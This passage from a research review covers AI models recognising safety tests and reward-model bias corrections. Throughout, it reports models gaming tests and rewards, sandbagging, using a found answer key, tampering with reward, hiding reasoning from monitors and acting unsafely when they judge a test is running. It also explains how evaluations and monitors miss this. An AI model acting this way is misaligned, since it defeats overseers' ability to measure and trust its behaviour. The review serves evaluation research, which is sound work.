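| Nemotron | Control | 16.5% | 18.6% | 49.5% / 61.5% | 71.0% | 6.5% | 27.3% |
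| Qwen3 | Original | 8.0% | 24.0% | 31.0% / 45.0% | 78.0% | 8.8% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3 | Test traits | 22.7% | 33.9% | 46.0% / 60.0% | 78.0% | 8.2% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3 | Control | 5.1% | 10.5% | 17.5% / 32.0% | 61.0% | 7.0% | 41.7% |
| GLM | Original | 50.0% | 95.5% | 63.0% / 71.5% | 84.0% | 26.1% | 18.7% |
| GLM | Test traits | 43.4% | 85.8% | 63.0% / 76.5% | 88.0% | 23.0% | 8.3% |
| GLM | Control | 44.9% | 95.2% | 62.5% / 69.0% | 86.0% | 43.5% | 8.0% |

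The documents about tests had a large and fairly consistent effect on Nemotron and Qwen3. Refusals of AgentHarm's harmful tasks rose by 21 percentage points in Nemotron and 15 in Qwen3, and Nemotron's harmful workplace actions nearly disappeared. The control, random web pages, made Qwen3 refuse less, so the documents' effect on Qwen3 looks even larger by comparison.

The GLM results are much weaker. After training on text about tests, GLM refused fewer harmful requests on AgentHarm and StrongREJECT. Its harmful workplace actions fell by more than half, but they fell just as far after training on random web pages, so the drop is not evidence that knowledge of tests changed its behavior.

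When the models did not refuse, their answers were usually less harmful than before. On AgentHarm's 0-to-100 scale, average harmfulness fell from 66 to 59 for Nemotron, from 76 to 71 for Qwen3 and from 49 to 36 for GLM. On StrongREJECT's 0-to-5 scale, no model improved by more than about a quarter of a point.

Deckenbach and colleagues also looked only at responses in which the model never mentioned being tested. Nemotron was still safer on five of six measures and Qwen3 on four, and refusals rose by about 9 points on average in each model. An evaluator who discards every response that mentions a test would still see higher scores. But a model may have recognised the test without mentioning it, so this check doesn't show how that knowledge affects its responses.

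### What the higher scores mean

The higher scores are a bias only if the models did not also become safer in real use, which the experiment didn't measure. Documents about harmful requests and ethical dilemmas may have made the models somewhat more cautious everywhere. Nemotron's refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 4.5 to 12.2 percent, which looks more like general caution than skill at tests.

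The Triggers benchmark can partly check whether a model behaves well only in tests, because such a model should improve more on the hypothetical requests than on the realistic ones. Nemotron fit this pattern, improving by 8.5 points on the hypothetical requests and 0.5 on the realistic ones. But Qwen3 improved by 15 points on both, and GLM improved only on the realistic ones.

This ambiguity makes the score hard to correct. If Nemotron behaves in use as it did before, all 21 points it gained on AgentHarm are bias, and a correction estimated from older models would miss them. If it did become safer, subtracting those points would penalise it for a real improvement.

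The study weakens the case for publishing a test's method while keeping its questions secret, because the documents described methods and still raised the scores. But they described tests in general, not any single evaluator's protocol. An evaluator that withheld its own design would gain little if thousands of published papers described similar tests. Deckenbach and colleagues recommend keeping both protocols and questions out of training text, and making tests resemble real use so that a model has fewer traits to recognise them by.

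### Metagaming

Reinforcement learning can make a model take graders into account without judging whether it is in a test. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) use "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario it has been given. The term comes from tabletop games, where a player metagames by using knowledge from outside the story to decide what a character does.

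In one task, the instructions forbade OpenAI's o3 model from using code for intermediate calculations. In its written reasoning, the model considered breaking the rule, noted that someone could inspect its tool use, and decided to comply. Good behaviour of this sort may stop when the model concludes that nobody is checking. Reasoning about being checked in this way is metagaming wherever it happens, including in ordinary use. The model can also be wrong about what earns a reward, and its reasoning often confuses training with testing.

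Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed o3 through part of its training for general ability, before any safety training. In alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend, the rate at which o3 explicitly said that a scenario was an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. That rate stayed at zero in tests of ability, but metagaming rose in both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in one task metagaming became steadily more common while the reasoning stayed about the same length. The model also began searching its working environment for a grader it assumed was there.

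The consequences of a score also affected how often the model reasoned about the evaluation. In a question-and-answer task, this reasoning became more common over training when the instructions warned that a score *above* a certain threshold would block the model's release, but not when a score *below* the threshold would block it.

The later training that prepared o3 for release, which included alignment training, had very uneven effects.

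| Task | Metagaming before | Metagaming at release | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problem | 62.1% | 58.3% | not given | not given |
| Questions where a high score blocks release | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Log that the model could falsify | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

The apparent success in the last row could mean that the model learned to behave well for better reasons, or that it learned to stop writing its metagaming down. OpenAI was still working on a way to tell these apart. In general, penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning can teach it to hide that reasoning without changing its behaviour.

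Metagaming was rare in everyday traffic. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01 percent of sampled conversations inside OpenAI with its coding agent, Codex, and in about 0.03 percent of sampled ChatGPT replies. These rates come from different models and count only what the models wrote down. Metagaming isn't harmful in itself, and in several tasks it became more common while misaligned actions did not.

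A more extreme experiment shows how much a model's behaviour can come to depend on a grader. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, researchers at Anthropic trained a large model on 80 tasks that they knew a model could pass by cheating. In simulations, the model launched unauthorised cyberattacks and tampered with its own reward, but it stayed aligned in tests with no obvious grader, so safety tests of that kind would have missed the problem.

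Training text and reward probably combine to make models anticipate tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Bharadwaj and Kirk of an open model, OLMo-3, which almost never mentioned being tested after pretraining alone. Such mentions became common after training on example conversations, fell after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and rose again with reinforcement learning. Yet some of o3's wording must have come from text it was trained on. In these tasks it used the word "Redwood", apparently after the safety organisation Redwood Research, more often than "OpenAI", and applied it to almost anything connected with tests or deception.

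### A length penalty as a correction

Training teams make corrections too. Many of them score answers with a reward model, a program trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Reward models tend to overrate long answers, so a team may subtract a penalty for length:

corrected reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens)/100

Here λ is the number of points the team takes off per hundred tokens. A flat deduction would change nothing, as with the tall robot and the racing boat, so the penalty has to grow with length.

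Even a penalty that exactly cancels a length bias can make answers worse if the length bias was offsetting a bias towards confidence. For example, a reward model might add 0.02 points per token for length and subtract 0.3 points for an expression of doubt. Suppose the trained model is unsure of a fact, and a 15-token warning would improve the answer by 0.1 points. Without a penalty, the warning gains 0.1 points for quality and 0.3 for length and loses 0.3 for doubt, so it raises the score by 0.1 and training keeps it. Once the team subtracts 0.02 points per token, the warning lowers the score by 0.2 and training removes it.

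In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in real training runs. They trained a small Llama model with a strong reward model, four times each with λ set to 0, 4 and 8.

| Average result | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of answers | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Confidence the model expresses | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
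| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The correction worked on length, but the model became more confident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor open-ended accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. But the researchers chose λ, the size of the penalty, rather than estimating it from the reward model's bias, so some of the lost accuracy may be due to too large a penalty.

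The penalty changed which answers scored best, and training moved the model toward those answers. Nobody chose this new target, whereas the team that moved its spare days from length to tone chose its own.

Predicting where the bias will go next is difficult. In training runs by Lamparth and colleagues, a length penalty had no clear effect on flattery, even though flattering answers tended to be shorter. They looked at more than 14,000 answers that eight models gave to people whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong, and the answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that models exploit a bias sooner when they can easily produce what it rewards. When the grader overrated certain wording, tone or self-praise, a small model soon learned to supply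 it. It was much slower to exploit a bias towards a rigid format, which it could produce in only 66 percent of attempts before training.

### Why an audit of the reward model misses this

Teams usually check such a correction by testing whether the reward still rises with length on a fixed collection of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed collection can distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the bias elsewhere or went too far, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer. Their proof constructs cases that have the same answers, reward model and penalty, and differ only in the model that the team is about to train. The score is therefore the same in every case, but training leads to different outcomes.

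The reason is the one Lucas gave. The team estimates the penalty from answers the model wrote before the penalty existed, and training then changes what the model writes.

A bias correction can appear to work when it is checked with the wrong measure. Lamparth and colleagues applied a published length correction to five reward models, and the average correlation between reward and length, pooled across all questions, fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same question, however, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter ones, and for three of them the link with length was stronger than before the correction. The researchers also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough to rule out that the bias had moved elsewhere. Ruling that out requires using the corrected reward to train a model or select answers, then measuring features that the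 correction did not target.

### Adding penalties as the biases appear

If each correction exposes another bias, a team could keep correcting. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) automated this for counselling and story writing. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent answers with their rewards, looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour, and can add one penalty. A judge then takes half a point off an answer for each listed habit it shows. The system drops a penalty when the habit disappears from the sampled answers.

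Without penalties, the reward kept rising, but the quality score on an outside counselling benchmark rose to 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 percent. In the writing task, almost every story came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. With evolving penalties, the reward was lower, but the counselling score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. The same model proposed the penalties and judged the benchmark, but two other judges also preferred the penalised version.

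The researchers also tried to repair the reward model. They collected about 15,000 pairs of answers that illustrated the habits they had found, and trained a new reward model on these and the original 30,000 or so pairs. When they trained against the new reward model, quality again rose and then fell while the reward climbed. Most of the habits that earned undeserved reward this time were new. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences had barely changed, from 78.5 to 78.6 percent, so the researchers could not have predicted this result from it.

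This was refitting, and one round did not reach a stable point. Frequent small corrections did better, probably because each one targeted what the model was doing at the time. But these corrections can address only habits that have already appeared, and the most common habits persisted at low rates throughout training. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn that repeated adaptation can also settle on blind spots that the model and its evaluator share. The result would appear stable when judged by that evaluator, but it would still be wrong.

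### Whether the effects of reading last

Deckenbach and colleagues gave finished models further training and tested them immediately afterward. In practice, models are trained on most of their text early on, and months of other training can follow, so the effect may fade.

Most of the evidence comes from models trained on documents about how AI systems behave, rather than documents about tests. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models from scratch on different text and asked each to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios. The documents added to the training text covered situations like those in one set of questions, but not those in a second set, which came from a textbook.

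| Training text | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The differences shrank after later training but did not vanish. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. The model trained on text about misaligned AI also did better than the ordinary one, so such text doesn't always shift behavior in the expected direction.

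Earlier work at Anthropic found a less persistent effect. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025) trained models on documents that discussed reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the task was for) but did not demonstrate it. In one model, documents depicting Claude as prone to this raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.1 to 7.2 percent, and documents depicting the opposite lowered it to 2.9 percent. Realistic later training removed the increase in the worst behaviour, such as overwriting the tests that grade a program, and left much smaller effects on other behaviour.

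OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports an attempt to repeat the result of Tice and colleagues on a model similar to o4-mini. One version was trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AI, another on the same number about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. All three were then trained to reason. They still differed in the expected order on questions like those in the documents, though by less than Tice and colleagues found. On five of seven more realistic chat tests, the two versions trained on these documents scored about the same. In tests of the model as an agent, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

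That is good evidence that such effects can fade, but it has limits. The OpenAI team added the documents after pretraining and left out safety training, and they acknowledge that 340 million tokens may have been too few. The two versions trained on documents also did at least as well as the third on every chat test, whatever the documents said. OpenAI suggests that the documents might make models better at recognising tests instead of more aligned. Deckenbach and colleagues were looking for this effect. Neither team checked whether knowledge of test design survives later training.

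Text used early in training might also have effects that don't show up in tests at first. Hu and colleagues took models that showed very little reward-seeking after later training, then rewarded them for cheating in a toy task. The models that had earlier been trained on text about a reward-hacking Claude became substantially more reward-seeking than the others.

### Misbehaviour that pleases researchers

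A change in a model's behaviour during a test doesn't show what caused it. Researchers often interpret the change as scheming, in which a model hides its real goals to avoid being modified. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the model may instead be giving safety researchers the interesting result they seem to expect.

They offer three pieces of evidence. First, models often judged that they were being tested even when the instructions said they were serving real users, and did so more often when a request read like a researcher's writing. The argument is that a scheming model that suspected a test should hide its misbehaviour, yet models in such experiments still misbehave when told they are deployed. Second, inside one open model, features associated with concern about ratings differed more between monitored and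 unmonitored conversations than features associated with getting caught did. Third, training models to be more sycophantic made three of four significantly better at telling researchers' requests from ordinary ones, with little increase in misalignment.

Baek and colleagues state that their results do not rule out scheming. They acknowledge that a careful schemer might doubt its own suspicion that it was being tested. The difference in the rating features was also about as large as the standard errors of the averages.

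The reason a model behaves differently in a test affects whether its score should be corrected down or up. A model that hides misbehaviour scores too well, but one that performs misbehaviour for researchers scores too badly, and lowering its score would increase the error.

### Removing safety research from training text

If models learn about tests by reading, developers could remove the relevant text. *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023) argues that a model can't deceive its overseers reliably unless it knows how training works, what overseers look for and how to tell a test from real use. It proposes leaving out the main forums for alignment research and, more drastically, machine-learning papers. It also answers four objections:

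- Models need this material to help with safety research. Developers could add it later, once they have checked that a model is safe.
- Removing it would make models less capable. The forums are a tiny share of the text, though the papers may matter more.
- Good training text is running out. Developers already discard other good text for weaker reasons.
- A very capable model could work out what is missing. Perhaps, but removal would probably still make that harder.

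*Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (Turner, 2025) raises a different concern about the same text, that models may imitate the badly behaved AI they read about. *Frontier AI shops should be filtering and generating AI*, a 2026 forum post, recommends that developers remove such material and add stories of helpful AI, because both cost little compared with the rest of training.

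In experiments by Tice and colleagues, adding good examples cut misaligned choices on the matched questions by 36 points, while removing most discussion of AI cut them by 14. Doing both worked about as well as adding examples alone. In the online discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, the researchers wrote that they did not expect to recommend removal, because it would leave models with a poor understanding of AI risk when people want their help with safety research and policy. Another participant argued that a model with no knowledge of reward hacking might generalise worse after discovering it in training, because it would lack the context to recognise the behaviour as a fault.

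Removal is more promising for a narrow topic. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This lowered a model's above-chance accuracy on a test of such knowledge by a third without hurting its useful abilities. The details of a particular safety test are a similarly narrow target, but general knowledge of how tests look is spread across news, fiction and ordinary technical writing. The filter that Tice and colleagues used flagged more than 9 percent of their pretraining documents.

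A model can still encounter text that was removed from its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) found in *Deep Ignorance* that models trained without certain dangerous knowledge could still use it when it appeared in the conversation, for example through a search tool. An agent with web access could look up a published protocol during the test, so an evaluator worried about this would have to leave the protocol unpublished and accept the drawbacks of secrecy.

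On present evidence, removing all of the research therefore seems unwise. Doing so has clear drawbacks, adding good examples seems to improve behaviour more, and the rewards that encourage metagaming would remain. Leaving out the details of tests still in use has little downside and seems worth doing. Its benefit is still a guess, because none of these studies removed only the descriptions of tests and then checked whether safety scores fell.

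## Correcting safety results for models that recognise tests

Suppose a model fails 7 percent of the time in ordinary use but only 2 percent when it recognises a test. The more often it recognises the tests in a safety evaluation, the further the measured failure rate falls below 7 percent. To correct for this, an evaluator has to know how often the model recognises tests and how much that changes its behaviour.

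### How often models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real chats and coding sessions. Each model read a transcript and answered up to five either-or questions about it, such as whether it came from a benchmark or a live product. A transcript's score is the share of answers that classify it as an evaluation. The researchers used these scores to calculate each model's AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen evaluation scores higher than a randomly chosen transcript of real use. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of three companies' model families.

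Small choices of method affect these figures. A set of questions that worked well for one model could lower another's AUROC by up to 0.08. In a comparison that used only real conversations, every model rated those involving Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. The identity of the model that wrote the replies explained about 11 percent of the variation in scores, although it was unrelated to whether the conversation was a test.

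Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their results are closer to an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, provided that it answers honestly. Developers' system cards more often report how frequently a model mentions testing without being asked. A model can start mentioning tests more often without getting noticeably better at recognising them. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which an early version of that model mentioned being evaluated 16.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.1. But when the institute asked it to distinguish tests from real use, it did about as well as earlier models.

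Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic research that found signs of recognition in a model's internal activity in about 26 percent of the problems in a programming benchmark and 16 percent of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1 percent of real conversations. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model mentioned a test in 1.1 percent of conversational turns, while in another 6.5 percent only its internal activity suggested awareness. If those readings are right, the model didn't mention the test in about 85 percent of the turns where it recognised one.

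Test recognition shows no sign of declining in more recent models. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more than earlier models did. It also reported that Claude Mythos 5 recognised tests at significant rates and that this recognition was "not always verbalized".

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The best evidence comes from experiments that directly change models' recognition of tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe one that OpenAI and the nonprofit Apollo Research ran on models trained against scheming. Covert actions became more common when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and less common when they introduced such reasoning.

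Comparing runs in which the model happens to mention a test with runs in which it doesn't is less reliable. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six models ordinary instructions with a hidden danger, such as mixing two bottles that turn out to hold bleach and hydrochloric acid. In some versions the model gave a single answer, and in others it controlled a robot step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39 percent of those where it didn't.

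Some of this 15-point difference may come from the setting rather than from suspicion. The models suspected a test in 19 percent of single-answer episodes but only 6 percent of step-by-step ones, and DeepSeek's unsafe actions rose from 2 percent in chat to 80 percent in the robot simulator. Suspicion would therefore be more common in the safer episodes even if it had no effect on behaviour. Alt saw no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation, guessed that "the eval probably wants the pour done", and mixed the bleach with the acid.

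Recognising a test can also make a model less careful. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) put 200 harmful requests to 35 open models and varied only the framing. The models complied with 18 percent of the original requests on average. Telling them that a grader would assess the answer reduced this to 13 percent, but telling them that the situation was real reduced it slightly more, to 12 percent. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points. A model may behave better or worse than usual in a test, depending on whether it takes the test for an exam or for fiction.

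The same researchers compared several measures of detection, behaviour and internal signals across models, and only 1 of 15 correlations was statistically significant. An evaluator therefore can't work out the size of a correction from a detection score. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports "only modest behavioral effects" so far, despite the increase in mentions.

Tests of ability can also give scores that are too low or too high. Apollo Research found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 deliberately did worse when clues suggested that a high score would lead its developers to remove the ability. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which web-research benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it, as Vishwarupe and colleagues recount, so its score on those questions was too high.

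### Leaving out runs that mention a test

The easiest correction is to discard every run in which the model says it is being tested and report the failure rate of the rest. In an invented example, the model mentions a test in 400 of 1,000 runs, and 2 percent of those runs fail, compared with 7 percent of the other 600. There are 8 failures in the first group and 42 in the second, so the raw failure rate is 5 percent and the corrected rate is 7 percent.

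Suppose that further training stops the model from mentioning the test in 300 of the 400 runs where it had done so, but changes nothing else. Six of those 300 runs still fail. The evaluator now keeps 900 runs with 48 failures, so the corrected rate falls to 5.3 percent.

| Situation | Runs that mention a test | Failures among the other runs | Raw rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 400 | 42 of 600 | 5% | 7% |
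| 300 runs stop mentioning it | 100 | 48 of 900 | 5% | 5.3% |
| All 400 stop mentioning it | 0 | 50 of 1,000 | 5% | 5% |

The model appears to have become safer, though its behaviour has not changed in any run. A team might cause this unintentionally by penalising odd remarks about tests because users find them annoying or because they look bad in a system card. OpenAI faced the same uncertainty when its o3 model largely stopped writing about oversight in one task.

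The corrected rate may have been wrong even before the training. Suppose the model also recognised the test in 200 of the 600 silent runs, and failed 2 percent of the time in those, as it did in the other runs where it recognised the test. Those 200 runs account for 4 of the 42 failures, which leaves 38 among the remaining 400. The failure rate without recognition is then 9.5 percent, not 7 percent.

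The correction could also be too large. Anthropic notes that the scenarios in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test were generally ones that a human reader would also find suspicious. The 400 runs may have failed less often because their scenarios were so crude that any model would refuse. If so, recognising the test had no effect, and the right failure rate for the full set of scenarios is the uncorrected 5 percent. The 1,000 results fit all of these explanations. To choose between them, the evaluator has to run the same scenarios with and without the signs that give the test away.

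This correction also requires reading the model's reasoning, which outsiders often can't do. In Alt's study, the two GPT models returned their reasoning too rarely to support a firm conclusion, and Anthropic said it generally couldn't see the reasoning of the other developers' models it compared with its own. An evaluator who could correct only some developers' results would penalise those who reveal more of their models' reasoning.

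If a model mentions a test in nearly every run, excluding those runs leaves few to count. In the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests. In all three scenarios, the model had often said that it was being tested, and Anthropic expected that it had also recognised the test in the other runs. Withholding the results avoids giving a misleading figure but leaves readers with no estimate of how the model would act in such situations.

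### Making tests more realistic

Evaluators can instead remove the signs of testing before the model sees them. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an automated auditor, a second model that invents scenarios and plays the people and tools in them. Adding a filter that rejected needlessly implausible messages from the auditor reduced Sonnet 4.5's measured awareness of being tested by about a fifth.

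In early versions of the robot tasks, models that met a hazard straight away often suspected a test, so Alt placed one or two harmless jobs from the same shift before each hazardous task. The 19 and 6 percent rates of suspicion come from this more realistic version.

A test can also start from a real conversation, with the model under test writing the final reply in place of the original one. The earlier replies still come from another model, which Li and colleagues found affects how test-like the conversation seems. Even after they had models rewrite up to nine of the last messages, which model wrote the original replies explained between 8 and 11 percent of the variation in how test-like the conversations seemed. They recommend starting from conversations with a model of the same family as the one under test.

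Changing the formatting makes it harder for some weaker models to recognise tests. In the study by Nayan and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, had an AUROC of 0.676 on ordinary transcripts. This fell to 0.508, close to guessing, when tests and real requests came in the same mix of formats, so the model had apparently been recognising the style of benchmark questions. But a model may still hold information about whether a prompt is a test even when its answers no longer show it. Classifiers that read the models' internal activity still had an AUROC above 0.98 on rewritten prompts for which the models' own answers were worse than chance.

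Making a test more realistic also changes it in other ways. A believable scenario may tempt a model more than a crude one, or make the right action less obvious. Either could raise the failure rate even if the model recognises the test just as often. If the measured failure rate rises from 5 to 7 percent after a redesign, an evaluator cannot attribute the whole increase to the model hiding its behaviour.

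### Steering a model to act as if deployed

Steering changes the model's internal activity during a test instead of changing the test itself. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can record the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtract those for "The following is a real scenario". The difference, called a steering vector, roughly represents fiction as opposed to reality. Subtracting it from the activations at every step should push the model towards treating a scenario as real.

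*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, tried this on a model whose deployed behaviour the researchers had chosen. They first trained it on documents saying that it writes type hints in its Python code during evaluations but not in deployment, and that a particular cue always means a test. They then trained it to use type hints in evaluations by repeatedly selecting suitable attempts of its own and training it on them.

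The finished model wrote more type hints in evaluations than in deployment, and steering made it act as if deployed even when the evaluation cue was present. The researchers built the steering vector from the model as it was before this training, so an evaluator could build one without having seen the behaviour it is meant to remove. The experiment's main strength is that the researchers knew the right answer and could check the steered behaviour against it. However, they planted only a single harmless habit, which is the main weakness, because a tendency to behave better in tests that developed over months of ordinary training might be spread more widely through the model and harder to switch off.

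Anthropic had no correct answer to check its results against when it steered Claude Sonnet 4.5. It picked 14 vectors that seemed related to testing, fiction or suspicion, and steered the model away from each in turn. The main test had 100 invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence of its own misconduct while nobody is logging its actions.

| Test | Runs that mention a test, no steering | Misaligned actions, no steering | Misaligned actions, with steering | Misaligned actions, Claude Sonnet 4 |
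|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tempting scenarios | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector | about 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

All 14 vectors reduced mentions of testing in the main test, but most produced misaligned actions in 5 percent of runs or fewer. Steering with ten random vectors of similar strength produced none, so disturbing the model alone did not explain the misbehaviour. An earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly, and with some vectors it misbehaved more often than Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests probably explained part of the improvement during training, and that the model had also improved in ways that did not depend on recognising tests.

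Replacing the measured 0 percent with a corrected 9 percent would be a mistake. The 9 percent is the highest of 14 results, each based on 100 runs, so some of it may be luck. The researchers also set the steering strength by trial and error, looking for the largest effect that did not make the model incoherent. In one example the steered model deleted files without discussing whether it should, which it rarely does when it misbehaves without steering. Anthropic suggests that the steering may have impaired its reasoning. The vectors might also encode some of the model's ethics along with its recognition of being tested, though Anthropic thinks this less likely. Each of these problems would make 9 percent too high, but it would be too low if the vectors missed some of the model's recognition.

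Steering requires access to the model's activations, which usually only its developer has. Like counting mentions, it could also become less reliable over time. A team that chose between training runs by their steered failure rates would tend to keep models whose recognition of tests the vectors failed to capture.

### What test results cannot identify

All three corrections are attempts to estimate how the model would behave without any sign of a test. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that test results alone cannot determine this. In the paper, a model is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on a signal Z that carries some information about whether it is in an evaluation E (mutual information I(Z; E) > 0). The definition doesn't require the model to have any belief about tests, so it also covers a model that has merely become used to the format of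 benchmarks.

The proof makes three assumptions:

- The evaluator sees the model's behaviour in only a limited set of interactions.
- A model's behaviour can depend on Z.
- There are at least two possible models that behave identically in all of those interactions and differently elsewhere.

Both models are then equally likely to produce any given set of test results, so no way of scoring the results can tell them apart. Repeating the same tests doesn't help, because the problem is not random error.

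Santos-Grueiro gives the example of software agents that must cross a bridge over lava. All 1,000 test layouts have guardrails, but only half of the real ones do. Three agents pass every test. The first avoids lava everywhere, the second steers by the guardrails and falls in when they are missing, and the third takes a risky shortcut whenever there are few guardrails.

The argument depends most on the third assumption, that a misleading model is among the possibilities. Santos-Grueiro shows that such a model can exist by using only ordinary fine-tuning to train a small version of Llama to comply when a prompt openly signals an evaluation and to behave differently when the prompt only implies one. An evaluator can't infer from this how likely a given model is to behave that way, and any conclusion about untested cases rests on some assumption about which models are possible.

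Vishwarupe and colleagues prove a related result about averages. Suppose an evaluator tests a model equally often in settings that look like tests and in settings that look like ordinary use, and reports only the overall failure rate. A model that always fails in one kind of setting and never in the other has a 50 percent failure rate, as does a model that fails half the time in both. The evaluator can fix this problem by reporting the two rates separately. Under Santos-Grueiro's assumptions, the evaluator has results from only one kind of setting and cannot do this.

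An obvious objection is that evidence can be useful without being conclusive. Santos-Grueiro agrees that tests remain informative, since they reveal concrete failures and rule out every model that would have failed them. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, also shows that the gap between tested and deployed behaviour has a limit. If R records whether the model is in a test or in use, each equally likely, and Z is everything the model sees, then

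gap in failure rates ≤ √(2 × I(Z; R)).

A model can behave differently in tests only to the extent that it can tell them apart from deployment. Suppose its only sign of testing is a yes-or-no clue that identifies the setting correctly 55 percent of the time. The mutual information between the clue and the setting is then about 0.005 (using natural logarithms), and the failure rates in testing and deployment can differ by at most 10 percentage points. A measured failure rate of 5 percent would mean a deployed rate of no more than 15 percent. If the clue is right 75 percent of the time, the limit rises to 51 points.

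Current models have much more than a weak clue that they are being tested. The lowest AUROC that Li and colleagues found, 0.76, already allows a gap of 31 points or more. The limit describes the worst case, in which a model uses everything it could know about its setting to behave as differently as possible. The evidence on behaviour suggests that real models do not do this. Santos-Grueiro notes that nobody can usually calculate the mutual information for long conversations. The formula is therefore more useful as a reason to weaken the signs of testing than as a way to calculate a correction.

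A developer could also weaken a model's sensitivity to those signs. In the same paper, Santos-Grueiro trained two open models so that a small classifier could no longer identify the setting from their activations. The training suppressed the planted misbehaviour without measurably reducing the models' usefulness. But in one case the classifier was reduced to guessing well before the misbehaviour stopped, and in another the misbehaviour stopped while the classifier could still identify the setting. An evaluator who relied on the classifier would have been misled in both cases.

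Evidence about whether recognising a test makes a model behave better or worse also narrows the range. If an evaluator has good grounds to think that it only makes the model behave better, the measured rate of 5 percent is a minimum for the same situations in real use. The results of Nayan and colleagues show why evaluators need to check this for each model and each kind of test.

### What a safety claim can still assert

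Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest adjusting the claim instead of the score. They define the evaluation differential, ED, as a behaviour's rate in test-like settings minus its rate in settings that resemble deployment. In their example, a model schemes in 5 percent of tests and the developer claims it will scheme in at most 10 percent of real cases. If other evidence puts the ED at −20 points, the deployed rate is 5 + 20 = 25 percent, and the claim is false even though the test seemed to support it. The claim is false whenever the ED is below the measured rate minus the claimed limit, which here is −5 points.

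The same rule applies to the 1,000 runs. If the 7 percent rate among silent runs is the right estimate for deployment, the ED is 5 − 7 = −2 points. With a limit of 6 percent, the model passes on its raw score of 5 percent but fails on its corrected score of 7 percent. Once training has stopped 300 runs from mentioning the test, the corrected score falls to 5.3 percent and the model passes.

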